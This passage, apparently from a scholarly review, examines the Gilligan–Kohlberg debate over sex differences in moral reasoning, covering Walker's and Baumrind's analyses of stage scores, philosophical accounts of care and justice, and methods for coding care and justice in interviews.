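Gilligan's argument was mainly about adults, and all four differences found among adults favoured men. Three came from studies by Norma Haan and Constance Holstein, the psychologists whose doubts about the scoring Gilligan had cited. Haan and her colleagues found that men scored higher than women both among people in their twenties and among those people's parents. Most of the mothers were housewives. In Holstein's sample, the men averaged 409 and the women 366 on the first test, but the difference was not significant three years later. Nearly all the men had careers in business, management or the professions, and only 6% of the women had jobs. The fourth difference came from Parikh's study in India, which compared self-employed professional men (326) with women who were mostly housewives (280).

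Walker argued that the men and women in these studies also differed in education and employment, so the studies could not isolate the effect of sex. In Kohlberg's theory, people develop partly by taking responsibility and hearing other points of view, and paid work and higher education offer many chances to do both. Studies of men and women with comparable education and jobs found no significant difference in stage scores. Even in the studies where men scored higher, women did not "fixate" at Stage 3. The most common stage was 4 for both sexes in Holstein's study and in the older group in Haan's, and 3 for both in Parikh's.

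The scoring manual also affected the results. All but two of the research teams that found a significant difference had used early versions, and scores from the original and current manuals correlated at only 0.39. When Holstein scored the same interviews under an older and a newer method, the men's most common stage was 4 both times, but the women's rose from 3 to 4 under the newer one. Anne Colby, Kohlberg's colleague, said the revisions should stop scorers from underrating women who talked about relationships, love and caring. Walker treated all this as a reason to discount the early differences. It is also fairly good evidence that Gilligan's complaint was correct about the scoring in use when she began to write.

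He found less support for another suspicion, that women did worse because the characters in Kohlberg's dilemmas are mostly men. Four studies had varied the sex of the main character. One found that men, but not women, reasoned better when the character was of their own sex, and another found this only among women. A third found better reasoning with a character of the opposite sex, and the fourth found no effect.

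### Baumrind's objections

Diana Baumrind, who had supplied some of Walker's data, thought he had analysed it badly. In *Sex Differences in Moral Reasoning*, Baumrind (1986) replied in the same journal that only the adult studies bore on the dispute, because critics of the scale claimed that women were missing from its top stages, not that girls developed slowly. Adult studies made up 16% of the studies in the combined test. No adult sample of 30 people or fewer showed a sex difference, but small samples often miss one, and four of the 11 larger samples did show one.

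She also objected to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Walker had used on several of the larger samples, including hers. The test compares the proportion of each group at or below each stage and uses only the largest gap between the groups. It assumes that few people have identical scores. On a scale with five or six values, nearly everyone has the same score as someone else, so the test tends to miss real differences.

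Baumrind's own data came from the Family Socialization Project, a study of well-educated white families in the San Francisco Bay area. One rater scored interviews with 158 mothers and 145 fathers using the 1971 manual, which still included Stage 6. The table gives the main stage of each parent's reasoning.

| Stage | Mothers | Fathers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 (7%) | 4 (3%) |
| 3 | 14 (9%) | 14 (10%) |
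| 4 | 52 (33%) | 33 (23%) |
| 5 | 72 (46%) | 82 (57%) |
| 6 | 9 (6%) | 12 (8%) |

The largest gap, 13.6 percentage points, is in the share scoring at Stage 4 or below, which is 49% of the mothers and 35% of the fathers. With groups of this size, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test requires a gap of nearly 16 points to be significant. Baumrind instead used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks everyone from lowest to highest and compares the two groups' ranks, and found that the fathers scored significantly higher. Her criticism of Walker's statistics was therefore justified, at least for this sample.

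The difference is still small. Baumrind objected to averaging stages, but if one does, the fathers' mean in the table is 4.58 and the mothers' is 4.34, a difference of about a quarter of a stage. The effect size *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, is about 0.26, so sex accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores. Equal numbers of mothers and fathers are at Stage 3, and Baumrind acknowledged that her data did not support the idea that women get stuck there. The fathers' lead came from the post-conventional stages, where the later manual changed the scoring most.

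Baumrind had a good answer to Walker's point about old manuals. She wrote that a researcher who discards the differences found with them must also discard the findings of no difference. That would put most of Walker's evidence in doubt. The objection applies only partly to Holstein's comparison because it concerns the same women's answers under two methods.

Walker and Baumrind disagreed most deeply about education. In Baumrind's sample, 54 fathers but only three mothers had a doctorate or a degree in law or medicine. Once she controlled for education, the effect of sex was no longer significant. For Walker, this would mean that schooling explained the difference. Baumrind replied that education is the best single indicator of a person's place in society, and that at its higher levels people absorb the values of the Western intelligentsia. If Kohlberg's scale rewards those values, and women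 have had less access to the institutions that teach them, then a researcher who compares only women and men with equal education removes the bias he was looking for. This objection seems right within limits. Walker's comparison still helps to answer whether being a woman lowers a person's score when her circumstances are the same as a man's, but it cannot show that the scale is fair to women whose circumstances are different.

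Baumrind also doubted that education and employment affect stage scores in the same way for both sexes. Education had a weak positive correlation with stage among the fathers (0.19) and almost none among the mothers (0.05), and women with jobs scored no higher than women without. Men scored higher than women among parents with at least a master's degree, but women scored higher among parents with two years of college or less, which Baumrind believed nobody had noticed before. That less educated group had 28 women and only six men, too few to support a general claim.

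The exchange, including Walker's rejoinder, did not rule out a small male advantage among some adults, and neither has later work. In a later analysis of moral judgment interviews, older men scored slightly higher than older women after the researcher adjusted for age and education, but sex accounted for only 0.3% of the variation.

### Women's scores on the Defining Issues Test

The DIT studies that Walker left out give even less support to the idea that women score lower. Stephen Thoma, one of Rest's collaborators, published a meta-analysis of them in 1986 and reported no meaningful difference between the sexes in average P scores. Thirty years later, Dunkel and colleagues summarized research on both kinds of test and concluded that most of it shows either no average difference or slightly higher scores for females.

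*Moral reasoning development* (2024), published in *Ethics and Behavior*, reports similar results in norms for the revised test. Females score higher than males on the postconventional schema and the N2 index at every level of education and in every age group, while males score higher on the maintaining norms and personal interest schemas. Since the personal interest schema includes Stage 3, this is the opposite of what one would expect if women were stuck at that stage. The schema also includes selfish considerations, so men's higher scores on it don't show that they care more about the people close to them. Women's higher postconventional and N2 scores don't show that they are better moral reasoners either, because DIT scores rise with liberal political attitudes, and a difference in politics could produce part of the gap.

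One of Baumrind's findings has a parallel on the DIT. Dunkel and colleagues analysed the scores of 52 boys and 54 girls aged 14 and found no significant effect of sex, but P scores correlated with intelligence at 0.56 among the boys and only 0.11 among the girls. Baumrind had measured education in adults, and neither sample was large or typical. Still, both results suggest that the sexes can have similar average scores for different reasons, which comparing averages would not show.

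The kind of dilemma may affect stage scores more than the sex of the person answering. Wark, in *The Effects of Sex, Sex-role, and Dilemma*, gave 110 undergraduates a short form of Kohlberg's test and also asked them about dilemmas from their own lives. Men and women did not differ in moral maturity. Both used lower stages for real dilemmas than for hypothetical ones, and lower stages for personal dilemmas than for impersonal ones. Gilligan was therefore right to see a problem in comparing women's real decisions with men's answers to invented dilemmas.

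### "A straw man"

In 1986 the feminist journal *Signs* published several criticisms of Gilligan's book and her reply. Two of the criticisms relied on Walker's review. In *How Different Is the "Different Voice"?*, Catherine Greeno and Eleanor Maccoby (1986) wrote that Gilligan had been "attacking a straw man". Similar numbers of males and females reached each Kohlberg stage at successive ages, so they thought it very likely that both sexes developed along the same path. They also pointed out that moral reasoning is closely linked to general cognitive development, in which girls and boys progress at the same average rate.

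Greeno and Maccoby did not deny that women might differ from men in other ways. In all 16 studies where people rated their own empathy, women rated themselves higher than men did. But when researchers secretly watched people who had a chance to help someone, women were generally no more likely to help than men. Most of those studies involved strangers, and Greeno and Maccoby suspected that any real difference would appear among friends and family, which researchers had not yet studied properly. They understood why so many women recognised themselves in Gilligan's book, but they objected that a claim about women requires a comparison with men, and that people had long used their intuitions about the sexes to hold women back.

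In *A Methodological Critique*, Zella Luria (1986) focused on how Gilligan had reached her conclusions. She wrote that eight men and eight women at each age were too few to represent the sexes, and that students from a Harvard course on moral development were hardly typical of students. She also objected to the lack of published scoring rules and to the way Gilligan's book combined interviews with pregnant women and with Harvard students, since the two groups had answered different questions. Luria thought this was a reasonable way to form a hypothesis but not to prove one.

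Luria also cited a thesis by Betsy Speicher-Dubin. Researchers had often assigned a married woman to her husband's social class. When Speicher-Dubin used the woman's own education and work history instead, the sex difference disappeared, and women scored slightly higher than men in one long-running Californian study. Luria stressed that men's and women's scores on psychological measures overlap far more than they differ. She feared that the idea of a separate female way of reasoning would give employers a new excuse to steer women into "appropriate" jobs.

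### Gilligan's reply

In *Reply to Critics*, Gilligan (1986) argued that her critics had missed her point. She was studying how people define a moral problem, which Kohlberg's test does not measure. An educated woman may be able to reason about justice when an interviewer asks her to, yet not see her own moral problems in those terms. Gilligan described her argument as interpretive, not statistical, and said she needed only one coherent example of a way of reasoning to show that psychologists had overlooked it.

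However, one example cannot show that women use care reasoning more often than men. Gilligan implicitly recognised this by also pointing her critics to new studies that had coded the answers of both sexes for care and justice.

Gilligan's critics accepted that girls and boys play differently, that women provide most of the care for young children, and that the sexes form friendships differently. They also accepted that education and social class affect moral development. Gilligan asked why education and class should affect it when experiences connected with gender did not, and she suspected that the reason was the way it was measured. Her question was fair, but different experiences can lead to the same result, and the critics had at least produced evidence about results.

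Gilligan's argument was weaker when she used the score data herself. She reported that Haan, in a reply submitted to *Child Development*, had found significant sex differences with the new scoring method, even after controlling for class and education. She also said that the most highly educated women in Baumrind's sample were less likely than other women or men to reach the post-conventional stages, because they were less likely to think in abstract principles of justice. Baumrind's figures do show these women scoring lower than equally educated men, but their median, Stage 5, was at least as high as that of women at any other level of education. Baumrind did not measure how the women framed moral problems, so Gilligan's explanation remained a guess.

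The score data are strong evidence against the belief that women typically stop at Stage 3 while men move on. Gilligan had taken this difference as a fact that needed a better explanation, but little of it remained under the later scoring. Her argument that the scale makes women look deficient was therefore much weaker, though Holstein's rescoring suggests that it had once been partly true.

The scores make it harder to claim both that women reason from care more often than men and that Kohlberg's scale undervalues care. If women relied more on care in Kohlberg's interview, and the scale marked care down, women should have scored clearly lower than men. Gilligan could keep both claims only by arguing that women set care aside when they answered Kohlberg's questions. To test that, researchers needed a measure of the concerns people raise that did not depend on the stage they reach. The scores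 do not settle either claim separately, because the scale could undervalue care for both sexes, and the scores give little direct evidence of which sex reasons from care more often. They also do not show whether care differs in kind from justice.

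## What separates care from justice, 1983 to the present

Whether care is a separate kind of moral reasoning is partly a philosophical question, and an invented case helps distinguish the answers. Helen is a 45-year-old surveyor whose father has had a stroke and needs someone with him during the day. The family could pay a carer, but her father hates having strangers in the house. Helen could give up a career she enjoys to nurse him. Her brother Mark lives just as near, but nobody has asked him to give up anything.

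### Kohlberg narrows his theory

Kohlberg admitted in 1982 that he had at first found Gilligan's work unwelcome and had preferred to read it as a study of the self, not of morality. He conceded more the next year in *Moral stages* (Kohlberg, Levine and Hewer, 1983), which presented his theory as a reconstruction of how "justice reasoning" develops and treated this as one part of a larger moral domain. In two essays in Kohlberg's collected papers (1984), the three accepted that his dilemmas did not draw out care and that his scoring manual did not fully assess it. He had built the dilemmas around conflicting rights and scarce goods, and had left out problems of concern for others that he couldn't put in those terms.

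Kohlberg denied that care and justice were equals. He distinguished two senses of "moral". In the first, a moral judgment is impartial and binds everyone. The second covers friendship, family life and generosity beyond the call of duty, where he thought standards varied more from person to person. He argued that special obligations of care presuppose the general duties of justice and go beyond them. On this view, Helen must respect everyone's rights, including her father's right to decent treatment. If she also gives up her career to nurse him herself, that is admirable, but nobody can demand it of her.

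The best argument for putting justice first is that affection is partial. Helen might lie out of love for her father to move him ahead of sicker patients on a waiting list. In *Justice, Care, and Gender* (1987, later reprinted by Larrabee), the philosophers Owen Flanagan and Kathryn Jackson agreed that care without justice can turn into favouritism towards one's own group. But they thought that justice without care could go wrong too, and they denied that justice comes first in a person's development. Every society, just or unjust, depends on adults who look after infants long before the infants can understand fairness. Annette Baier had similarly argued that Rawls's just society would not outlast its first generation without parents who love their children.

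Flanagan and Jackson also pointed out that a consideration can take priority whenever it applies and still apply only rarely. Helen should certainly not cheat other patients, but she probably isn't tempted to. She mostly has to think about her father's fears and how much she can bear.

Kohlberg sometimes suggested that care and justice merge at Stage 6 in a single principle of treating people as ends in themselves. He had no evidence for this, since he had found nobody at Stage 6. Lawrence Blum, a philosopher who defended Gilligan in *Gilligan and Kohlberg* (1988), objected that Kohlberg held several incompatible views, treating care in some passages as a personal matter with no moral standing, in others as a lesser form of morality, and in others as an equal partner of justice. Blum also found Kohlberg's wording tentative, and thought he might not have been satisfied with his own answer.

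### Two kinds of duty

In *Two Moralities?*, the German sociologist Gertrud Nunner-Winkler (1984) tried to explain the difference between care and justice without a second morality. She used Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. Perfect duties forbid acts such as killing, stealing or lying, so a person can obey them at all times and towards everyone by refraining from those acts. An imperfect duty, such as the duty to help others, requires each person to judge whom to help, when and how much, because nobody can help everyone all the time. Falling short of an imperfect duty is only a lack of virtue rather than a wrong, as breaking a perfect duty is.

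Nunner-Winkler argued that Gilligan's ethic of care is mainly concerned with imperfect duties, and the ethic of justice with perfect ones. A woman in Gilligan's article wondered about buying shoes when others had none, and Nunner-Winkler took her to be asking how far an imperfect duty extends. Helen has the same difficulty, because no rule specifies how many hours at her father's bedside are enough.

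This account also suggests why women might seem to reason differently. The sociologist Talcott Parsons had observed that among relatives and friends, a person who refuses to help has to justify the refusal, while in a more limited relationship, such as between a clerk and a customer, the person asking for help has to justify the request. If women spend more of their lives among family and friends, they may feel bound to meet any need that arises, even though they hold the same moral principles as men.

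Nunner-Winkler rejected Gilligan's claim that an ethic of justice ignores circumstances, arguing that it does so only if perfect duties have no exceptions, as Kant believed. Kant held that one may not lie to a murderer even to save a friend. Kohlberg, by contrast, thought Heinz should steal the drug, even for a stranger. He was putting the imperfect duty to save a life above the perfect duty not to steal, which Nunner-Winkler called, with some irony, "a radical female position". She added that if the right to life created an unlimited duty to save everyone, we might all have to rob banks to feed the starving. Kohlberg presumably did not believe that, so he too must have been relying on circumstances.

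Nunner-Winkler's argument is less convincing where she separates moral questions from questions about the good life. The women in Gilligan's abortion study talked about jobs, independence and the kind of person they wanted to be, and Nunner-Winkler thought most of this had little to do with right and wrong. By the same reasoning, Helen's attachment to her career would be a personal interest and not a moral consideration. Yet an imperfect duty requires Helen to judge how much to give up for someone else, and she can hardly do that without considering what she would lose.

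Nunner-Winkler and Rainer Döbert interviewed 112 people aged 16 to 22, and she compared males and females of similar education and age, just under 50 of each. If females felt imperfect duties more strongly, more females than males should have wanted a doctor to give a dying woman in pain a fatal dose of morphine, but 24 females and 30 males did. When asked about a family quarrel, 12 females and 14 males took the particular circumstances into account. She did not consider this an adequate test, but the results did not support the idea that women are more attentive to need or context.

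### An ambiguous figure

Gilligan thought that care and justice differ in how a person sees a problem. In papers from 1986 and 1987, she compared them to the two ways of seeing an ambiguous figure, such as the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. The viewer can switch between the images but can't see both at once. In the same way, she wrote, the two orientations "organize both thinking and feeling". Helen can see the same facts from either orientation. From the justice orientation, she sees a conflict between her father's claims and her own, and an unfair division of work between her and Mark. From the care orientation, she sees a frightened man, a daughter who is close to him, and the hurt that each choice might cause.

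If Gilligan was right, Nunner-Winkler's explanation is incomplete, because Helen has to decide what kind of problem she has before she can use a list of duties to settle it.

Flanagan and Jackson found the comparison partly helpful. Some people do have trouble understanding talk of rights, and others have trouble understanding talk of love. In disputes such as the one over abortion, people may disagree about what the problem is before they disagree about the answer. But Flanagan and Jackson thought the comparison failed at the crucial point. People see a picture in an instant, whereas they think about a moral problem over time and can take in as much information as they like. One person can think both that Heinz should steal the drug because the dying woman is his wife and that she should have it because a life matters more than a druggist's profit. Helen might ask Mark to take two days a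 week because that is fair, and choose for herself the days when their father has the treatment that frightens him most.

They also denied that every moral problem is equally open to both readings. Someone could see the repayment of foreign loans as a matter of love between nations, or a mother could see every kindness to her children as something she owes them, but the world would be worse if people adopted these readings. Unlike someone looking at an ambiguous drawing, a person facing a moral problem therefore has to judge which reading suits it.

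Gilligan gave a psychological answer, tracing both orientations to early childhood with her colleague Grant Wiggins. A small child wants equality and independence because it is much weaker than its parents, and its deep attachment to them prepares it for love and compassion. Gilligan took her explanation of the difference between the sexes from the sociologist Nancy Chodorow. Where mothers do most of the childcare, a boy has to separate from his mother to think of himself as male, while a girl can go on identifying with her. On this account, one person could find the two orientations hard to combine even though they don't contradict each other.

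Flanagan and Jackson replied that the experiences of weakness and attachment overlap a great deal. They added that if fathers did more of the childcare, boys and girls might not grow up with such different attitudes. So even if this account of childhood is true, it describes the effects of one way of raising children and does not show that care and justice are inherently incompatible. Flanagan and Jackson also found that Gilligan variously described the two orientations as incompatible alternatives, as complements, and as each deficient without the other.

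They also doubted that two orientations were enough. Courage, moderation and ideals such as personal integrity don't fit easily under either one. They wanted an account of bad care too, since care can be insincere or coercive, or can serve a need that would be better left unmet. If Helen nursed her father in a way that kept him helpless because she liked being indispensable, she would be attending closely to the relationship while harming him.

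### Can principles do the work of care?

Blum defended care against not only Kohlberg but also what he called impartialism, the view that morality consists of universal principles that a person reaches without favouring anyone, including herself. Kant's ethics takes this form, and so does much utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare. In Blum's reading of Gilligan, a moral agent responds to a particular person with whom she has a history, and understanding that person is itself a moral achievement.

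An impartialist could reply that Helen is applying a general principle, such as "look after your parents when they are ill". Blum answered with the example of two adults watching the same children in a park. Both believe that adults should protect children from harm, but only one notices that a child is playing too roughly and may hurt another, so only she knows that the principle applies. Even then, the principle may not be enough for her to decide what to do. Blum imagined a father whose daughter has hit her younger brother. Before he punishes her, he should know whether she will take the punishment as more proof that he prefers the boy. Similarly, Helen needs to know whether her father objects to a paid carer out of pride or fear, or because he hopes she will offer to stay.

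This is a good argument that grasping principles is not enough for moral maturity, but a weaker argument that care is distinct from justice. A judge or an employer also has to notice which facts matter before applying a principle of fairness, and Blum allowed that his point might hold outside personal relationships. Both care and justice may therefore require attentiveness.

Blum had a better argument for distinguishing care from justice. He wrote that an act done purely from duty may fall short of what a close relationship calls for, because the other person also wants it to express affection. If Helen's father discovered that she was nursing him only because a principle required it, he might feel he had lost his daughter even though she was still nursing him.

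Many impartialists can accept this by holding that justice sets limits within which people may act from love. On this view, Helen may not steal from her employer to pay for her father's treatment but is otherwise free to follow her affections. Blum replied that this leaves care with a very large role, since many situations among family and friends raise no question of justice. He also thought these impartialists had to explain why compassion for a friend seems morally better than a desire for ice cream when both may be permissible, which a theory that only sets limits can't do.

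The psychologist Mary Brabeck noticed that Gilligan's ethic has its own universal imperative, to hurt or abandon no one. Blum agreed that Gilligan meant care as a morality for everybody, but argued that following this "principle" requires the feeling and perception that Kohlberg left out, so impartialists gain little by calling it a principle. The remaining disagreement between Gilligan and a moderate impartialist is mostly about what ultimately justifies care, and they might well give Helen the same advice.

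### Care without the gender claim

Other critics thought Gilligan had identified something important but doubted that it was specific to women. In *Women's Rationality and Men's Virtues*, the psychologist John Broughton (1983) re-examined her interview transcripts. He began with one of her favourites, a 35-page interview with a young woman, subject 63. Subject 63 talked about responsibility and suffering, as Gilligan's theory predicted, but she also said, "People suffer, and that gives them certain rights", and argued that Heinz should steal the drug because of a universal duty to prevent death. Subject 32, a man whom Gilligan had used as an example of male reasoning, said he would steal for his wife out of love and not because he had to. For him, morality meant being decent to people and not hurting them.

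Broughton opened his article with a passage from subject 15, a man who described having "a great mother complex", wanting to help people, and valuing closeness above everything else. Broughton presented the passage as a classic example of the connected self that Gilligan attributed to women, and revealed that the subject was a man only several pages later.

Broughton, like Gilligan, chose his excerpts to make a point, and three transcripts can't establish how often women or men use either voice. They do show that one person can use both in a single conversation. If an interviewer had asked Helen about her decision, she might have said that she couldn't bear to leave her father alone, and then that Mark had no right to leave everything to her.

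Broughton also described justice as the form care takes towards people we will never meet. A government can't have a personal relationship with every stroke patient, but it can give them all a right to treatment. If he was right, the difference between care and justice depends a lot on distance. This fits Helen's case fairly well, although she also has a question of justice to settle with her brother.

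The anthropologist Carol Stack (1986) questioned the claim that women and men differ in moral reasoning, using evidence from outside the white middle class. *The Culture of Gender* drew on the life histories of Black Americans who had moved from northern cities back to the rural South. Women and men alike described strong obligations to their families and home places, and spoke of morality in terms of responsibility and reciprocity. Stack suggested that poverty and the racial order of the rural South had given Black women and men similar experiences of work and reward, and so a similar sense of themselves in relation to others. She called her analysis preliminary because she had collected the interviews for another purpose and with other methods. It is evidence that a difference between the sexes is not universal, but it doesn't show whether one existed among the people Gilligan studied.

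In *Beyond Gender Difference to a Theory of Care* (1987), the political theorist Joan Tronto asked whether the care orientation comes from feminine psychology, the work of looking after people, or a subordinate place in society. She observed that working-class children and members of minority groups also differed from privileged men on Kohlberg's model, a difference that a theory about women alone can't explain. She also noted that no one had analysed the interviews from Gilligan's abortion study by race or class.

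Tronto feared that people who spoke of two equal moralities would soon assign one to each sex and treat care as women's private business. She wanted philosophers to develop care as a moral and political theory in its own right. Helen's problem would then include why her society leaves nursing to relatives, usually daughters. Puka, who had described Gilligan's levels as ways of coping with men's power, similarly wrote that even at the most advanced level, a woman takes personal responsibility for balancing her needs against other people's and pays little attention to the institutions that make this so hard. Tronto acknowledged that people's tendency to care most for those closest to them was a serious difficulty for her own project. A political theory of care has to explain what people owe to everyone else, and when a caring person should turn to justice for the answer.

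In *Beyond Caring*, the philosopher Marilyn Friedman (1987) argued that Gilligan's "different voice" would matter even if it were not typically a woman's. Broughton had argued that Gilligan's whole framework would fail without the difference between the sexes. Friedman replied that philosophers had neglected close relationships, whether or not women thought about them more than men did.

She also proposed that Western culture has a "division of moral labor", in which ideas of femininity and masculinity include different virtues, vices and standards of conduct, even if women and men reason alike. This could explain why so many readers recognised themselves in Gilligan's book although the evidence for a difference was thin. It also explains why Helen's relatives might think her cold if she keeps her job but never think the same of Mark.

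Friedman argued that care and justice overlap, because care must be just to be morally adequate. If the family lets Helen give up her career merely because she is the daughter, it is treating her unfairly, however much everyone loves her father. Friedman therefore distinguished the two orientations differently, by whether a person's main commitment is to a particular individual (care) or to rules, values and principles (justice). Helen may be devoted to her father as the man he is, or she may believe that adult children should support sick parents. The two commitments usually lead to the same actions, but if he had been cruel to her, she might still believe in the principle when she was no longer devoted to him.

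Friedman's version of the distinction is a smaller claim than the one that made Gilligan famous, and it is easier to defend. It doesn't require two incompatible ways of seeing or a separate list of problems for each orientation, and it can be true even if women and men reason about morality in the same way.

### Gilligan's restatements

After her reply to critics in 1986, Gilligan published *Meeting at the Crossroads* (1992), a study of girls' development written with Lyn Mikel Brown, and *Joining the Resistance* (2011). *In a Human Voice* (2023) returns to the subject of her first book, with "human" replacing "different" in the title. Its chapters include "Why Nobody Talks about the Abortion Decisions" and "In a Different Voice: Act II", and its epilogue is on the ethic of care.

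In November 2025, Japan's Inamori Foundation awarded Gilligan the Kyoto Prize in Arts and Philosophy. The foundation's citation, in the Kyoto Prize's *Carol Gilligan* (2025), attributes to her the view that patriarchy sorts human qualities into masculine and feminine ones and devalues care as merely feminine. An ethic of care that responds to a person's own needs as well as other people's would therefore help free both sexes. On this view, the trouble in Helen's family started long before the stroke, when Helen learned that it was selfish to mention her job and Mark learned that looking after their father was not his concern.

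The foundation also credits Gilligan with seeking an "enmeshment" of care and justice as part of a fuller human maturity. This idea is much closer to Flanagan and Jackson's position than to Gilligan's own comparison of care and justice to a figure that nobody can see both ways at once. The foundation does not explain how to combine the two when they conflict, and the philosophers who wrote about Gilligan in the 1980s did not agree on this either.

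In its citation, the foundation states that women facing moral dilemmas are more likely than men to put human connections first and to look for solutions that preserve relationships. This claim is less cautious than Gilligan's 1986 reply, in which she made no statistical claim of her own, and a prize committee's summary is not evidence for it. The foundation also describes *In a Different Voice* as based mainly on interviews with adolescent boys and girls, although much of the book's argument about care came from the women in the abortion study.

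## Measuring care and justice in women and men, 1983 to the present

The Kyoto Prize citation claims that women are more likely than men to put relationships first. Testing this requires listening to many women and men talk about moral problems and counting how often each kind of concern comes up. Nona Lyons, who worked with Gilligan, published a method for doing this in 1983.

### Coding what people say

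Lyons, in *Two Perspectives*, described two schemes for coding interviews, one for whether people describe themselves as separate from others or connected to them, and one for whether the considerations they raise about a moral problem are justice or care. She asked people about dilemmas from their own lives, so they decided what counted as a moral problem. Mitchell Hamline (2026), an American law school, summarises her two moralities in a chart. In the care column, moral problems are problems of relationship, and a person deals with them by keeping people connected, promoting their welfare, and preventing or relieving harm.

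Suppose that Helen, the surveyor whose father has had a stroke, told an interviewer this:

"Dad panics when there's a stranger in the house. I promised Mum I'd look after him. But Mark lives just as near, so it isn't fair that it all falls on me. If I insist on a carer, Dad might stop talking to me. And I'd be miserable without my job."

The codes below follow the categories that Rothbart, Hanley and Albert (1986), in *Gender Differences in Moral Reasoning*, took from Lyons.

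| What Helen mentions | Category | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Her father's panic | Concern for another person | Care |
| Her promise to her mother | Obligation or commitment | Justice |
| Mark's share of the work | Fairness | Justice |
| Her father's silence | Keeping up a relationship | Care |
| Her own misery | The self as someone to care for | Care |

Three of Helen's five considerations concern care, so the coder would classify her as predominantly care-oriented. For a finer measure, a researcher could report that 60% of her considerations concerned care.

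Some of these codes are debatable. Helen may have made the promise out of love, but it counts as justice because it is a commitment. Rothbart and her colleagues fixed the codes for common phrases in advance. They counted "I had no other choice" as justice, because it expresses an obligation, and any mention of following one's own wants or feelings as care. Yet one woman in Gilligan's abortion study said she had only one choice, and Gilligan cited her as an example of care that had gone too far. In *The Effects of Sex, Sex-Role, and Type of Moral Dilemma* (1992), Wark sorted conflicts into types and classed concern for oneself as justice, whereas Rothbart's team had classed it as care. Two studies can therefore disagree about women and men partly because their coders followed different rules.

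Coders in the same study agree fairly well. Rothbart's two coders agreed 83% of the time on the five interviews they both coded. Wark's raters came within 10 percentage points of each other on 70 to 79% of the responses they both scored, depending on the kind of dilemma.

Lyons's method records the concerns that people raise without prompting, which a stage score can't do, but it doesn't measure how well they reason. A sulky complaint about unfairness and a careful argument about equal shares would each count as one justice consideration. Lyons also made coders choose between care and justice. Rothbart's team gave both codes to statements such as "You shouldn't get involved if you don't care about the person", which is a rule about caring. Wark scored each judgment as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% care and took the average, usually over about seven judgments per dilemma. These changes matter if Friedman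 was right that good care has to be just, because a coder who must choose can't record that a judgment combines the two.

According to Rothbart and her colleagues, Lyons interviewed 32 people aged 8 to 60 and found that females mostly raised considerations of care and males mostly considerations of justice. About 36% of the males mentioned no care considerations, and 37% of the females mentioned no justice considerations, but each percentage represents only about half a dozen people. The researchers had selected the participants for high intelligence, education and social class, as they had Jake and Amy.

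### Levels of care, and ratings of both orientations

The psychologist Eva Skoe developed a different instrument, the Ethic of Care Interview, to measure how mature a person's care reasoning is. The person discusses hypothetical dilemmas and one from real life, and a rater uses a manual to place the answers at one of Gilligan's three levels or in one of the two transitions between them.

Helen could answer at any of these five points. At the first level, she keeps her job because nursing her father would ruin her life. In the first transition, she starts to wonder whether that is selfish. At the second level, she resigns because a good daughter would, and in the second transition, she asks why being good to her father has to mean ignoring herself. At the third level, she looks for a way to care for both her father and herself, perhaps by introducing a carer gradually while she is still at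 home.

For *Are Moral Reasoning, Sex Role Orientation and Prosocial Behaviour Linked?*, Sochting (1991) gave 90 Canadian undergraduates the interview and a questionnaire about traits people think of as masculine or feminine. On the hypothetical dilemmas, students of either sex who described themselves in mainly masculine terms tended to put their own needs first, while those who described themselves in mainly feminine terms tended to put other people's needs first. Students who claimed both sets of traits reasoned at the highest levels. This is close to what Gilligan would have predicted, since she thought each sex matures by learning from the other's view. However, the students' level of care reasoning was unrelated to a measure of how much they helped other people, so the interview may be a better measure of how people talk about care than of how much care they give.

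A care interview can't show whether someone prefers care to justice, or would have thought of care without being asked about it. It may also have its own bias. Sochting cites a psychoanalytic critic, Sayers, who found it ironic that a concern for one's own rights scores low on Gilligan's levels and high on Kohlberg's stages. A person who reasons mainly about rights could look immature on a care interview for much the same reason that Amy looked immature on Kohlberg's interview.

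The quickest way to measure both orientations is to ask people to rate them. In a 1986 study that Wark describes, Ford and Lowery asked people to write about a moral conflict of their own and then rate how much it involved care and how much it involved justice. The two ratings are independent, so Helen could score high on both, whereas on a percentage scale a higher score for care means a lower one for justice. But the questions mention both concerns, so the ratings can't show which of them a respondent would have thought of unprompted. The Defining Issues Test has the same weakness.

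Ford and Lowery found no sex difference in the ratings. Women were more consistent in their use of care and men in their use of justice, though later researchers did not confirm this. Women also thought their conflicts were more important and involved harder decisions. Both sexes used more care reasoning in more important conflicts, so a woman might score higher on care simply because she had described a more serious problem.

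### Fifty students and three dilemmas

Rothbart and her colleagues wanted to know whether the dilemma affects a person's orientation. They interviewed 25 men and 25 women, all students at the University of Oregon, about three dilemmas. The first was the Heinz dilemma, which they expected to prompt reasoning about justice. The second was how a person should make decisions about physical intimacy, which they expected to prompt reasoning about care. For the third, students described a moral dilemma from their own lives, such as leaving home, lying for a friend, cheating on a partner, or facing pressure to take drugs. The coders did not know each student's sex.

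| Dilemma | Women with mostly justice statements | Men with mostly justice statements | Average share of justice, women | Average share of justice, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz | 16 of 22 | 22 of 24 | 65% | 70% |
| Physical intimacy | 4 of 25 | 6 of 24 | 35% | 38% |
| The student's own | 7 of 25 | 13 of 23 | 41% | 54% |
| All three combined | 5 of 23 | 14 of 23 | | |

Some of the groups have fewer than 25 people because the researchers left out students whose statements were evenly split.

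These results can support different conclusions about women and men, depending on how they are analyzed. The bottom row, a comparison like the one Lyons made, shows a clear and statistically significant difference. But this method treats a student who gave 51% justice statements the same as one who gave 90%. When Rothbart's team instead compared the average share of justice statements, the difference between the sexes was only marginally significant, while the effect of the dilemma was very large. The women's share fell by 30 percentage points between the Heinz and intimacy dilemmas, while the largest gap between women and men on any one dilemma was 13 points.

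Every student used both orientations in the interview, so the researchers did not replicate Lyons's finding that many people use only one. They acknowledged that giving some statements both codes may have contributed to this.

The 13-point gap on the students' own dilemmas is not trivial, at about 0.7 of a standard deviation going by the published averages and spreads. The researchers tested whether the gap varied between dilemmas and found no significant variation, so the study does not establish that women and men differ most when they choose the problem. With only 25 people of each sex, however, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

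The students' answers about Heinz also matter to the dispute about stage scores, because Gilligan could reconcile her claims with women's scores only if women set care aside when answering Kohlberg's questions. Most of the women in Oregon did something like that: 16 of 22 gave mostly justice statements about Heinz, but 18 of 25 gave mostly care statements about their own problems. The men also favored justice more when discussing Heinz than when discussing their own problems, but the difference was smaller.

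### Girls and boys

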